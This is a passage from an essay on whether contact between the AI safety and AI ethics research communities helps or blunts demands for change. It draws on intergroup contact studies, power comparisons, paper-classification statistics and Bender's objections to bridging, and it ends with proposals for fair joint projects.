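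| Outcome | All contact, all studies | Good contact, holding bad contact constant | Bad contact, holding good contact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived injustice | −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Collective action | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Support for reparative policies | −0.07 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

Reimer and Sengupta conclude that good contact no longer had any association with support for change. This slightly overstates the result for perceived injustice, where they estimated a 95% chance that the correlation was still below zero. The conclusion seems right for collective action, but the figures for policies come from only three studies. If bad encounters are what mobilise people, a friendly workshop would not persuade ethics researchers to drop their demands, but they might make fewer if the safety community stopped insulting them.

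Contact can also affect what the stronger group is willing to give up. Hässler and colleagues report that members of advantaged groups who have more positive contact tend to support equality more. Vezzali and colleagues find the evidence mixed. In a survey of white Americans by Jackman and Crane (1986), those who had good contact with black Americans had better racial attitudes but supported policies against inequality in housing and employment less.

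### Which community is stronger

In most of this research, it is clear which group has more power. For the AI safety and AI ethics communities, the answer depends on what one counts as power, and the two disagree.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, add detail to the ethics side's complaint about influence. In their account, some of the safety community's allies are political advisers with conflicts of interest, and governments have framed their response to AI in the safety community's terms. They cite an October 2023 Politico article whose headline describes a "billionaire-backed network of AI advisers". Some people in the safety community dispute that they have more resources than the ethics community, and those who were mocked for their concerns have reason not to feel dominant.

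| What a community might have more of | Reasons to think the safety community is ahead | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Wealthy donors and some AI companies have paid for its research and campaigns | There seems to be no good total for either side that includes university salaries and public grants |
| Company posts | Companies that had pushed out ethics researchers later invested in alignment | OpenAI broke up its superalignment team in 2024 |
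| Access to government | Britain and the United States founded "safety" institutes, and three American states passed frontier safety laws | In 2025 the American government dropped "safety" from its institute's name |
| Academic standing | Bengio and Hinton, both Turing Award winners, share its concerns | The ethics community has two established conferences of its own, and the safety community has none |
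| Public sympathy | Its warnings made headlines around the world in 2023 | People in survey experiments thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones |

The safety community has probably had more influence on companies and governments since 2023. The ethics community is stronger in academic publishing, and perhaps with the public. But this balance could differ in another country or change within a couple of years, as the changes at Google and at the British and American institutes showed.

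Bristow and colleagues seem to have become less sure of the companies' commitment to alignment. In the 2023 version of *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, they wrote that companies which had fired ethics researchers often "now invest heavily in Alignment". In the September 2024 version, they added "or at least pay lip service to".

The comparison with the experiment is also flawed, because the stronger students handed out the credits themselves, while safety researchers decide what ethics researchers get only when they sit on a grant panel, hire for a company or advise a minister. Otherwise executives, donors and politicians decide, and they have disappointed both communities. Safety researchers may therefore be the weaker group in their own relationship with these decision-makers. A safety researcher on friendly terms with her company's managers might expect them to be fair and ask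 for too little.

An ethics researcher could reply that her own salary and job title are irrelevant because she speaks for people with much less power, such as loan applicants whom a biased system rejects. Bristow and colleagues report a related criticism, that the safety community consists mainly of highly educated white men from fairly affluent backgrounds, who may not see why such harms are urgent. A professor of AI ethics has some power herself, but a bargain that suits her may still leave out the people she speaks for.

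### Why most confrontational papers come from the ethics side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 1.48% of ethics papers as confrontational, against 0.34% of safety papers, which hints that ethics researchers feel they are the weaker side. The difference does not arise because ethics researchers write about safety more often, since a smaller share of their papers refer to the other field at all. Among papers that do refer to it, the gap is wider, at 5.5% against 0.9%.

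Unequal power would explain this, because people who benefit from the current arrangement have little reason to attack anyone. Vezzali and colleagues cite several studies in which members of stronger groups preferred to talk about what the groups had in common. Safety papers also fit that pattern. They are almost twice as likely as ethics papers to combine the concerns of both fields, superficially or in depth (4.85% against 2.55%).

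But training in critical theory could also explain the figures, and much of the safety collection is technical work, which leaves little room for attacking anybody. Or ethics researchers may have concluded that the safety community is wrong. If power is the main cause, confrontational ethics papers should have become more common after 2023, when governments took up the safety community's concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their data, so this would be fairly easy to check.

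Their figures also offer weak evidence that researchers who get on with the other side may demand less. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discussed whether public overseers have enough knowledge and legal authority, compared with one of the 21 ethics papers that tried to bridge the fields. But by a rough calculation, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and 13 of the 38 bridging papers from the safety side did discuss oversight.

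### The case against bridging

Some people object to the very idea of reconciliation. In July 2023 Emily Bender, one of the four researchers who had replied to the pause letter, published an essay called "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". A schism is a split in something that used to be whole, so if the two communities were never one, nobody can restore their unity. Their separate origins support her title. Bristow and colleagues trace the safety community's roots to mid-twentieth-century control theory, and say that in many cases the two sides have had little to do with each other.

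Bristow and colleagues also cite Bender's essay for some of the harshest charges against the safety community, including the charge about eugenics and the claim that its concerns have no value. If the safety community's work is worthless, compromise is a mistake regardless of which community has more power, because treating that work as one of two reasonable sides gives it credibility it hasn't earned.

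Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of present or near-future technologies. Anyone who accepts this might think that a shared field of "safe and ethical AI" has no subject matter.

Some people who favour bridging have milder worries about it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers can invoke the other community's concerns as cover without changing their own methods or priorities. They also accept that bridging might sometimes weaken useful regulation, in which case confrontation could serve people better.

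Bristow and colleagues reply that those who reject bridging are probably a minority, and that many people would support it in return for reasonable concessions, but they offer no survey evidence. Their better reply uses the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. Nearly everyone shares the concept of justice, but people have different conceptions of what it requires. Someone can likewise reject one conception of AI safety, along with its beliefs about the place of superhuman machines in history, and still want to develop a better one. This answers the charge of eugenics well, because a research programme can outgrow objectionable origins, but it does not answer critics who think the danger itself is imaginary.

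Cooperation can also include open disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's critical bridging includes debates and adversarial workshops. They want researchers to distinguish disputes about facts from conflicts of values, and not to pretend that everyone agrees. The experiment on course credits is evidence against friendly talk that leaves out the inequality, but it is much weaker evidence against this kind of cooperation.

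### What would make contact fair

Saguy and colleagues recommended encounters that address both what the groups share and the injustice between them. Vezzali and colleagues found some support for this in a questionnaire given to 195 Italian students, nearly all of them women. Talking about differences was associated with more motivation for social change, but only among students who had repeated good contact with immigrants. Vezzali and colleagues suspect that a single meeting about differences in power would achieve little and might backfire, because members of stronger groups tend to avoid the subject. It might therefore be better for a joint AI workshop to discuss money and influence at its third or fourth meeting than at its first.

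Hässler and colleagues propose that contact is compatible with demands for equality when it meets both groups' needs, including the weaker group's need for empowerment, and when people address the inequality openly. Their model is theoretical, and they say some parts of it are untested.

Open discussion is not enough, however. The stronger students discriminated just as much after discussing differences as after discussing common ground, so control over the credits has to change too. In a joint AI project, the funder could publish the budget, divide it before the work starts and give each community half of the votes on what to study. Either side should be able to publish a dissent, and to leave without losing its share of the money. These rules would also protect safety researchers where they are the weaker side, such as on a project run by a university's ethics centre.

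The weaker community should also keep meeting on its own. In the two studies where Reimer and Sengupta could check, members of disadvantaged groups who had more contact with their own group were more inclined to take collective action, with a correlation of 0.12. Joint events should therefore add to the ethics community's conferences, not replace them.

Concessions can make these arrangements more credible. Safety researchers could publicly accept that talk of extinction helps AI companies. In return, ethics researchers could acknowledge good faith where they find it, as Bristow and colleagues recommend, and criticise particular ideas without condemning everyone who has worked on them.

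Participants' friendly feelings would be a poor measure of whether this had worked, because the students with less power in the experiment felt friendly too. A funder should also track who receives grants and posts over the following year, and check whether ethics researchers still publish criticism of their partners.
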